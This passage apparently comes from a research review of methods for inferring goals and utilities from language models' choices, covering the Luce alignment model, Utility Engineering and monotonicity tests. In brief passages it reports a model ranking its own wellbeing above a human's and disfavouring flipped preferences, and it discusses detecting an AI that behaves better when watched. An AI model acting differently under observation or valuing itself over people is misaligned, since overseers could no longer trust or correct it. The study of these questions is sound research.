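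Starting with tasks where the goal is known may be more promising for language models. Researchers can tell a model to maximise money, record its mistakes, and then allow for those mistakes when interpreting the choices it makes without instructions. This works only if the model makes the same kinds of mistakes in both cases. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and the bundle-of-heuristics account suggests the same is true of models.

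A known bias can make choices more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational agent walks away whatever the rewards are worth, so we learn nothing about them from its choice. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more, so we learn which one it prefers.

False beliefs can also look like odd preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model how likely various unknown facts are and what it would decide. They then fit the cost function that best explains its decisions given those probabilities, which lets them attribute a bad decision to mistaken beliefs or to misaligned preferences. This assumes that the model's decisions are based on the probabilities it reports. If they aren't, the fitted costs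 will also reflect the mismatch.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether it makes sense to describe a system as wanting anything at all. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict a system from its physical workings or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whichever is more useful. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics. A thermostat can be described either way, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Even if a Go-playing network only reacts to the board without looking ahead, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

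In their formal version, a device is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a system that optimises some function, with occasional errors. Let x be the inputs and y the outputs. M_d(y | x) is the probability of those outputs averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g(y | x) is the same average over all the agents. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

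P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

The experiment used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The triangle could be described as an agent whose goal was one of the balloons, or as a device that responded only to its own last move and what was in the cell ahead. A device could face 24 possible situations with four moves available in each, which allows more than 10¹⁴ sets of rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under each description, so a lower number means a better fit.

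| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the random path, the difference is 144.11 − 141.64 = 2.47, so the path is e^2.47 ≈ 11.8 times as probable under the device description. With equal starting odds, the probability of a device is 11.8/12.8 ≈ 0.92, but it is only about 0.54 for an observer who first thought an agent ten times as likely. The straight path to the magenta balloon is stronger evidence, and it favors an agent by e^6.85, or roughly 940 to 1.

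The 0.92 is misleading, though, because the triangle was not following rules either. A hypothesis that gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6 on the random path, better than either description. Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses it is given. If researchers compared a coherent goal with a poorly chosen set of heuristics, the goal could come out as more probable without describing the language model well.

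Whether a path looks like an agent's or a device's also depends on what counts as an agent. On another path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turn towards a different one. Agents with one fixed goal scored 92.14 and devices scored 64.49. A lower score means a better fit, so the path looked like a device's. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.30, and the path looked like an agent's. A language model that pursues different aims in different conversations raises the same difficulty, and one way to handle it is to fit several rankings to its choices.

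The result also changes if the set of devices includes every possible program, because some programs plan towards goals. Describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer by at most the length of an interpreter that runs agents, which limits how strongly any amount of behavior can favor the agent description. This matters for the imitation account because a network that has learned to portray a person with goals is roughly a program that plans towards goals. The comparison tests only whether a goal is a compact summary of the choices, so it can't tell a coherent goal from a consistent character either.

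### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two categories with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They take a utility function U and consider agents that pursue it with every level of competence, but are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these agents predicts the actual behavior than a uniform guess does. For one decision among n options, it is:

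MEG = max over β of E[ln p_β(choice)] − ln(1/n)

Here p_β gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), and E averages over what the system does. Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

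A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. This is the minimiser problem again, but it matters less here because the score measures how unlikely it is that the behavior relates to the cheese by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a sign could show whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese. They also show that easy goals produce lower scores. In a grid with a cliff, they widened the target from one square to four, and the score of an optimal policy fell because more policies would have done well by chance.

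The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher measures. If the utility function can depend directly on the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. That is a problem for most preference surveys, where the model only writes A or B. Computing the score also requires running different policies in the environment, so a record of past choices isn't enough. It would make more sense to score a model working as an agent, where its actions have results that researchers can measure separately.

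*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways a policy could arise. The first is picking a policy at random, and the second is picking a reward function at random and then finding a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second process divided by its probability under the first. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to guess which process produced a policy. If the two processes are equally common and the classifier is 80% sure that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In artificial environments with ten states, the best clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies rarely did.

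They also tried an analogous test on LLaMA-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta. They trained some copies on every token of a set of math answers and others on only one or ten random tokens per answer, as a stand-in for sparse rewards. A classifier could tell the two groups apart from their internal activity, even for copies trained on a different set of math problems. The training therefore left a detectable trace, but this is much weaker evidence about goals, since learning from one token per answer doesn't obviously give a model goals.

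### Whether agency depends on the observer

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every such measure depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. They say agency requires a boundary around the system, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behavior that adapts in light of that goal. An observer has to decide what counts as each of these. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any system. The observer also chooses the boundary, for example by deciding whether a stick is part of the person holding it.

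It is especially hard to decide what counts as the agent in a language model. It could be the network, the Assistant character, or the network together with its sampling software and the instructions in its prompt. A preference that belongs to the character may disappear when a new prompt produces a different character, so an observer who treats the character as the agent could find a stable goal that an observer who treats the network as the agent does not.

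The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof for later. It still allows some answers to be better than others. Once two researchers agree on the outcomes, the boundary and the rival hypotheses, they can test which hypothesis better predicts new choices. But they can't report that a model is goal-directed without saying what they agreed on. Predictive success is one possible rule for choosing a frame, and Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers compare it with other rules.

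### Separating a person's preferences from a machine's

An assistant that chooses for someone may follow that person's preferences, its own, or some of each. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, describes this with the Luce Alignment Model. Under the Luce rule, a chooser picks each option with a probability proportional to its utility. If ρ(x, S) is the probability that the AI picks x from a menu S, the model is:

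ρ(x, S) = α · u(x)/Σu(y) + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv(y)

The sums run over every option y in the menu. The person's utility function is u, and the AI's is v. The AI's compliance, α, is the probability that it follows the person on a given occasion. Alignment is separate from compliance and refers to how similar u and v are.

A single Luce rule keeps the ratio between two options' probabilities constant whatever else is on the menu, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suleymanov proves that the mixture has this property only if α is 0 or 1, or u and v are proportional. So if the mixture describes the AI correctly and the ratio changes with the menu, the AI has preferences of its own and follows them some of the time.

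Suppose a person picks x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and picks x over y with probability 3/5 when z is missing. The AI picks each of the three options a third of the time, but without z it picks x with probability 7/15 and y with 8/15. The ratio of x to y has moved from 1:1 to 7:8. Write h for the person's probabilities, S for the full menu and T for the menu of x and y. Then:

α = [ρ(x,S)ρ(y,T) − ρ(y,S)ρ(x,T)] / [ρ(x,S)h(y,T) + h(x,S)ρ(y,T) − ρ(y,S)h(x,T) − h(y,S)ρ(x,T)]

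The numerator is 1/45 and the denominator is 2/45, so α = 1/2. Subtracting half of each of the person's probabilities from the AI's and doubling the results gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The AI's own utilities are therefore in the ratio 1:2:3, the reverse of the person's ranking. The ratio of x choices to y choices changed because z is the AI's favorite. When z is available and the AI picks x or y anyway, it is more likely to be following the person, who prefers x.

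When the person's choices are recorded, this works whenever the AI's choices differ from them. If the two are identical, the AI may share the person's preferences or may just be obedient, and the choices can't show which. The difference matters if the AI later becomes less obedient. Without the person's choices, the method needs at least four options and a ratio that changes with the menu. It can then recover both utility functions in nearly all cases, but not which is the person's and which is the AI's, so α = 3/4 looks the same as α = 1/4. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in the field to detect an AI that behaves better when watched. That comparison would require knowing whether α in the field is above or below one half.

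The Luce model avoids the planner problem by assuming that people and AI systems both tend to pick what they value. An AI that shared the person's values but reliably got the choices backwards would look like an adversary with v = 1/u. Changing ratios could also come from noise that is correlated between similar options, or from an AI with several rankings of its own. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an AI that may misread which options are on the menu, so a choice that looks like a different preference could be a misunderstanding.

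Suleymanov's examples use invented probabilities, and existing surveys of language models mostly can't supply real ones. Forced-choice surveys offer only pairs of outcomes, so x and y never appear together on two different menus. To use this method, researchers would also have to offer the same outcomes in groups of three or four, and repeat each question often enough to measure small changes in the ratios.

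## Fitting one utility function to a model's choices

The most direct way to look for a coherent goal in a model is to assume that it mostly picks what it values, fit one utility function to its choices, and see how much the function explains. The function should fit well if the model has a coherent goal, but it might also fit well if the model has consistent habits or a good grasp of human opinion. A good fit is therefore evidence of a coherent goal only where those other explanations predict a worse fit.

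### Choices from a budget

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy. Sydney Afriat in 1967 and Hal Varian in 1982 turned the idea into a test for any finite list of purchases, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) adapts the test to language models. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, the purchase reveals that x is at least as good as y. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that if x is revealed at least as good as y, directly or through a chain of such comparisons, then x must have cost at least as much as y when the shopper bought y.

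Purchases satisfy this axiom exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of them (Afriat's theorem). A chooser whose purchases satisfy it will also pass any other consistency test on those purchases. Many different utility functions usually fit the same purchases.

Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, the shopper buys five pears. Five apples would have cost only $5, so the shopper must prefer the five pears. When the prices are reversed, the shopper buys five apples, although five pears would have cost only $5. Together, these choices imply that the shopper prefers each bundle to the other, so no utility function over fruit fits them.

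The critical cost efficiency index measures how bad such a violation is. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the rejected bundle cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains. In this example, both rejected bundles cost half the budget, so the index is 0.5. The shopper looks like someone with consistent tastes who wastes up to half the money. The index can equal 1 even when the axiom fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that random prices avoid this problem when the chooser always spends the whole budget.

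Simple habits can pass the test perfectly. A shopper who always buys only the cheaper fruit never violates the axiom, and neither does one who always buys equal numbers of both fruits or always spends half the money on each. A utility function fits each habit, but none of these shoppers needs to consider trade-offs between the fruits.

In an early study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. Depending on the setting, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The average index was above 0.997 in all four settings, higher than in a parallel experiment with 347 people.

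The score dropped significantly when Chen and colleagues gave the prices as points per unit instead of units per point. The budgets were the same, so a stable preference between meat and tomatoes can't explain the drop. Andrews also notes that these tests used only two goods and few budgets. He cites later work in which giving a model a specialist role, such as "biotechnology expert", made its choices much less consistent, and he recommends testing consistency within one role at a time. That is a sensible way to evaluate an assistant, but a well-defined character would explain a pass as well as a coherent goal would.

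### Scores for five hundred outcomes

Many outcomes that matter for AI safety have no price, so researchers compare them in pairs and allow for noise. The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, is a random utility model in which each outcome's utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher draw, which gives:

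P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If μx = 1.0, μy = 0.4, σx = 0.6 and σy = 0.8, the square root is 1 and the probability is Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. Halving both standard deviations would raise the probability to Φ(1.2), or about 0.88. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

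The same formula can also describe a population in which each person has fixed tastes but tastes differ from person to person. In that case, 0.73 can be the share of people who prefer x. If people's tastes for one outcome vary independently of their tastes for another, a model that answered each question as a randomly chosen person would fit the formula as well as a single noisy individual with a goal would.

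When Mazeika and colleagues first released *Utility Engineering* in February 2025, it was by far the largest application of this method to language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation", and tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. They asked about only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, favoring pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and had rarely been compared. From twenty answers to each pair, they fitted a mean and a variance for every outcome, 1,000 numbers in total. They then checked the fit on randomly chosen held-out pairs.

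The fitted scores predicted GPT-4o's majority answer on 92.0% of the held-out pairs. The same procedure reached 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.7% for the random chooser. Mazeika and colleagues report that the share of randomly drawn triples of outcomes that formed cycles fell below 1% in the largest models, though their figure for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5%. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, generally had better fits.

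The result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with separate sets of outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. Accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 94.4%, and the lowest accuracy for any model on any set was 88.9%. However, the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior.

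These numbers rule out random answers, but a crude ranking could produce them. Suppose a chooser sorted the 500 outcomes into six equal grades from terrible to wonderful, always picked the higher grade, and flipped a coin within a grade. Two random outcomes would have different grades about five times in six, so scores that captured the grades would predict 5/6 + ½ × 1/6, or about 92%, of its choices. A cycle could occur only when all three outcomes shared a grade, which is true of about one triple in 36. A quarter of those would be cycles, or about 0.7% of all triples. Nothing shows that GPT-4o works like this, but most people could sort asteroid impacts, coffee mugs and cures into six grades and largely agree, so a model that had learned common opinion should do about as well.

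A utility function can also fit choices that come from a set of separate rules. If one rule adds points for lives saved, another adds points for money, and a third subtracts points for disasters, the total is a utility function. The fit gets worse only when a rule's effect depends on which outcomes are being compared, as when one person's frailty matters only if the other person is healthy. The high accuracy is therefore evidence against a set of rules that often depend on the comparison in this way, at least for these outcomes and this question.

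### Gambles, means and internal scores

A stricter test is whether a model values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared them with these averages. The average gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. The gap was also smaller in more capable models when the probabilities were unstated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average over the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

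This is better evidence for a coherent goal than a low cycle rate, because people often violate expected utility, as in the Allais paradox, and a model that copied ordinary human choices should make similar errors. But training text also includes textbooks that explain how to value a gamble, and better models are better at arithmetic. The test also depends on the distances between utilities. The Thurstonian model estimates these from how often answers vary, so assuming a different kind of noise would change them.

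To test whether models value things as means to an end, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob either gets promoted or burns out and leaves, and his chance of promotion is 70% if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. Larger models' utilities followed this pattern more closely. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, so the agreement is not automatic. The agreement could still come from human opinion, since people approve of hard work and also expect it to be rewarded.

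The same researchers looked for utilities inside the networks by recording a network's internal activity as it processed a single outcome. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of that activity, to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's fitted utility. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the probe predicted choices little better than chance. On one with 70 billion, it was nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Large models therefore carry information about how good an outcome is before the alternative is presented, which counts against the explanation that their choices come from rules that apply only to particular pairs. But a network that predicts what people write also needs to represent how good or bad people would find an event, so the probe doesn't show whether the evaluation belongs to the assistant or to the people whose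 writing the network predicts. Training the same probe on base models, which have no assistant character, would help separate the two.

The utilities of different models also became more similar as the models improved. If each model had developed its own goal, there would be no obvious reason for the goals to agree. Shared training text is the more natural explanation, though similar post-training at different companies could contribute. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this convergence is more serious than an ordinary bias in the data, because a utility function has more structure and can guide choices. That is a reason to care about the models' learned opinions, but not evidence that the utilities reflect anything more.

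Another of their experiments supports the imitation account more directly. They told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each one. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One network can therefore produce very different value systems when told to play different characters. The utilities fitted without such an instruction may likewise belong to the Assistant character.

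Training can also change a model's default preferences. The researchers used about ten thousand examples of opinion to train Llama 3.1 8B to answer as a simulated assembly of citizens would vote. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so this training was enough to give the model a different and fairly predictable set of preferences.

### Lives, money and time

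The most widely discussed results are exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from various groups and fitted a curve for each group, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of people. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of people at which their utilities are equal. In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives, and one atheist life is worth about ten Christian lives. The model's own wellbeing also ranks above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny ranking one country's people above another's.

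Because the curves are logarithmic, these exchange rates are very sensitive to the slope of the curves and the gap between them. Suppose two groups have the same slope, a = 0.5, and their curves are 1.15 apart. The exchange rate is e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10 to 1. With a slope of 0.25, the same gap would give about 100 to 1. When the curves are nearly flat, the model barely distinguishes one life from ten, so a small lean toward one group becomes an enormous ratio. The lean may be real, but calling it a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one suggests a deliberate trade that may never have been part of the model's reasoning.

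The exchange rates don't clearly favor any one account. Most people say that lives are equal, so the rates don't match stated human opinion. They could come from a coherent goal that ranks nationalities. A learned habit of favoring groups that the training text presents as disadvantaged would also explain some of them, but it wouldn't easily explain Japan's high value. A finer test would check whether the same rates appear when the model allocates medicine or money, where a goal about lives should also apply.

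Discounting gives clearer evidence of imitation. The researchers had each model choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 one to sixty months later, and found the amount at which it was indifferent. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to, and fitted an exponential one poorly. The two curves can differ greatly over long delays. Suppose an exponential and a hyperbolic chooser both value money ten months away at half its face value. The exponential chooser values money sixty months away at 1/64 of its face value, so would want $64,000 then to give up $1,000 now. The hyperbolic chooser values it at 1/7 and would accept $7,000.

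Exponential discounting never reverses a plan just because time has passed, so a chooser with one stable plan for its money has reason to use it. Imitation of humans predicts the hyperbolic curve, which a coherent goal gives no reason to expect. Hyperbolic curves also fitted better as models became more capable, so greater capability did not remove this human quirk. Mazeika and colleagues emphasize instead that the curve gives the distant future considerable weight. They excluded models with inconsistent discount curves, and every question offered money immediately, so they did not observe any model reversing a plan.

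Larger models were also less favorable to outcomes that gave them coercive power, and to futures in which their own strong preferences had flipped. An agent protecting a goal would dislike having its preferences flipped, but most people would also say they don't want to lose their deepest values. We would expect an assistant character trained to be harmless to dislike having coercive power.

### Objections to the interpretation

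Critics question how much the forced choice reveals. Someone forced to pick between two strange states of the world may reject the premise but answer anyway, and the answer might have little to do with what they would do in real life. A model with no other information might predict what a typical person in its training data would say. Defenders reply that economists routinely use forced choices, that a random utility model represents indifference as an even split, and that meaningless answers would not fit a utility function so well. They also argue that hypothetical values matter, since we would worry about someone who said they hated a country's people even without evidence that they would act on it.

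The reply rebuts the claim that the choices are random, but not the claim that they are predictions of human opinion, because such predictions would also be orderly.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depend on the wording by translating the questions into seven languages, adding typos, changing the option labels and placing the questions after long software-engineering logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable within the default character. But correlations between average scores can stay high while many individual choices change, and Wasson and colleagues found that averaging could produce a tidy ranking that matched none of the original sets of answers.

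The order of the options caused more trouble. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in either order. It chose the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum fell to $1,000. The researchers conclude that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference. As further evidence, they report that averaging the two orders improved the fit across many models.

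The car example supports their reading, because the bias disappears when the stakes differ enough. The improved fit is weaker evidence, because averaging would also cancel out a meaningless bias toward the letter A and improve the fit in the same way. An even split can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, so Ajayi and colleagues improve one of the options.

Another difficulty is that each outcome describes a change from a starting point that the question doesn't specify. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that believes cancer has already been cured and so sees little value in news of a cure. They found that this caused little distortion in practice, but it could matter in questions about saving lives. A model may read "ten people in a country are saved" as news about conditions there, so its answer would depend on what it already believes about that country.

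The good fit may also be specific to one kind of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked models to judge flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms for a person with stated preferences. If an item x is worth U(x) dollars and costs p, the offer is worth U(x) − p, so different types of question should lead to the same dollar values, but they did not. These judgments concern a user's preferences rather than the model's own, but they show that a model can be consistent in one question format without having a single set of values that fits its answers across formats. Even within forced choices, a single ranking may not be the best description, since Chawla and colleagues report that several rankings predict choices better than one.

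### Costs implied by medical decisions

Decisions with uncertain results can reveal preferences that a list of outcomes misses. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues gave four models patient records and asked them to diagnose a certain condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes, and causes of fever and crying in children. In a separate conversation, each model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition.

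Let p be that probability, and let missing an illness cost c_FN, a false alarm cost c_FP and deferring cost c_D. The expected cost of a diagnosis is (1 − p)c_FP, the expected cost of ruling the illness out is p × c_FN, and deferring costs c_D whatever the probability. Suppose a model rules out illness below 12.5%, diagnoses it above 50% and defers in between. At 50%, diagnosing and deferring have the same expected cost, so c_D is half of c_FP. At 12.5%, ruling out and deferring have the same expected cost, so c_FN is eight times c_D. The model therefore treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. Real decisions don't follow such exact thresholds, so Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs with a random utility model.

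They then calculated how often each model chose the option with the lowest expected cost. The table compares the costs that models reported with the costs fitted to their decisions.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
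| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities would be a poor guide to these decisions. The fitted penalties predicted the decisions much better, but some were easy to predict. In several settings a model deferred almost every time, which a very small penalty for deferral can explain without any careful weighing of missed illnesses against false alarms. A trained habit of recommending caution would produce the same choices.

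The last column shows high consistency, but it also contains the best evidence against one stable set of costs. When the models were reminded of their own probability estimates, they deferred less, and the implied cost of deferral rose. The reminder should have changed nothing if they were already using those estimates. The models seem to decide differently when a probability is stated. A rule triggered by an explicit probability would explain this, while a coherent goal would explain it only if the models were not using their beliefs properly before the reminder.

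Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The costs implied by the models' choices usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. Knowing a model's costs still helped to predict how much the instruction would improve its decisions. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56 when the prediction assumed the model would adopt the new costs exactly, and 0.91 when it used the costs the model actually adopted. A utility function can therefore usefully summarize a model's behavior under one prompt even if the next prompt changes the function.

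### Sharing money and searching for a job

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted utility functions to models' choices in two economic tasks and got very different results. They used open models, most with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the much larger models that companies now sell.

In the dictator game, player A offers a share p of a pot of money to player B. In this version A keeps the whole pot if B refuses, so a selfish A should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot. To explain this, Cook and colleagues used a utility function from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt that subtracts a penalty for inequality. For offers up to half, it is:

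v(p) = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p)

If α = 0.2, keeping everything is worth 0.8 and splitting evenly is worth 0.5, so A keeps everything. If α = 1, keeping everything is worth 0 and an even split is still worth 0.5. A switches to an even split once α exceeds 0.5. Offers above half incur a further penalty. For most models, the fitted aversion to inequality was stronger than people typically show in experiments. Gemma 3, which always offered nothing, was an exception.

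The fit is close, but Cook and colleagues acknowledge that this utility function is flexible enough to explain almost any behavior in the game. Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended offering about 6% when it advised player A, but offered about 29% when the prompt addressed it as a player and about 51% when asked to play the role of "Player A". When the researchers disguised the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, offers moved toward zero. A stable dislike of inequality could explain these changes only if it depended on how the game was described.

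The models' explanations suggest that they were imitating discussions of the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In this game, A loses nothing if B refuses. Yet Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3's explanation for the opposite choice contained the same mistake, describing it as a bet that B would accept something rather than nothing. An explanation written on request may not reflect how a model chose, but these explanations fit the way offers changed when the game was disguised.

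The job-search task required planning. Each day an unemployed worker receives a benefit b and a job offer at some wage. The worker can accept and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse and wait for another offer. The worker also has a small chance of dying each day. To maximize lifetime income, the worker should accept wages above some threshold and refuse those below it. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the threshold indicates how patient the worker is.

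Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit. This is a dominated choice, because refusing every offer would have paid more. Cook and colleagues allowed for occasional slips and checked whether each set of answers had a threshold. Gemma 3's answers had one nearly every time. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost everything. Some thresholds were so low that no degree of patience could explain them. Versions of Phi 4 trained for extra reasoning did worse than the ordinary version.

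Where the researchers could estimate a discount factor, the averages were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8 a day. Even at 0.8, a model would value money ten days away at only about 11% of its face value, which is far more impatient than people usually are. But the models may have been bad at the calculation. A worker who wants the highest income but can't work out the right threshold would also look impatient, so the poor fit is weaker evidence about values than the dictator results.

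Skill doesn't easily explain why the estimates changed with how the task was described. Describing it as a job search rather than the sale of a financial asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's estimated discount factor by 0.46 and lowered Phi 4's by 0.38. The models sometimes identified the job search as a textbook problem, so they may have given a remembered solution instead of answering as they usually would.

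## Testing whether preferences hold when an option is improved

A good fit to a fixed list of outcomes is weak evidence of stable values, because the fitted scores only have to predict more choices among the same outcomes. Sorting the outcomes into six crude grades could predict those choices about as well as GPT-4o's utilities did. The scores also don't cover outcomes outside the list, so they can't show whether the model would apply the same reasons to a new case.

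If a consistent model prefers one option to another, it will still prefer that option after we improve it. For example, if a model would rather a person be happy for ten minutes than an alligator be saved from death, it should also choose ten minutes of intense happiness over saving the alligator. We can predict this without knowing how much the model values happiness or alligators.

### One hundred ladders

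Ajayi and colleagues applied this test to ten models. They tested six of them both with and without reasoning, which is text the model writes to work through the question before answering. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They call each set of seven a ladder. In their example, the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", is version 4. Version 1 describes a faint flicker of contentment, and version 7 describes happiness more intense than any the person has felt.

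GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders. For a ladder to be kept, GPT-5.5 had to prefer the better version in at least 95% of direct comparisons and sort the seven shuffled versions into exactly the intended order. It also looked for steps that changed something besides the intended property. This third check removed a ladder only if there was strong evidence of such a step. Nine ladders passed it, and 115 were inconclusive and kept. One hundred ladders remained after all three checks, but some may still vary more than the intended property.

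Each of the seven versions faced the same 30 statements about other subjects. The model chose 20 times for each pair, ten in each order, which gave seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, for each ladder and statement. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, there were 3,000 such curves per model. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇. Here are two invented curves:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
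|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve, wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Failing curve, wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

In the failing curve, the model usually picks version 4 over the statement but usually picks the statement over version 5. If it also prefers version 5 to version 4, its majority answers form a cycle. A dip doesn't always produce a cycle. If version 5 had won 11 times, the curve would still fail, but the model would usually prefer both versions to the statement.

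GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an assistant from the Chinese company Z.ai, failed this test when it compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator. The ladder's win rate fell from version 3 to version 4 and again from version 6 to version 7. The first drop may have happened because the model favors detailed descriptions, since version 4 is a seven-word sentence and the versions around it are longer and more detailed. If so, version 4 would do worse in many ladders. Counting how often drops occur at each position would help to test this.

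### What the models did

When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of their curves passed when they compared versions with outside statements. The models therefore nearly always recognize the better version, but they don't consistently use that judgment when the alternative is something else.

The table lists the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways. The last two columns show how often the seven versions showed a statistically significant upward trend.

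| Model | Curves passing, no reasoning | Curves passing, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
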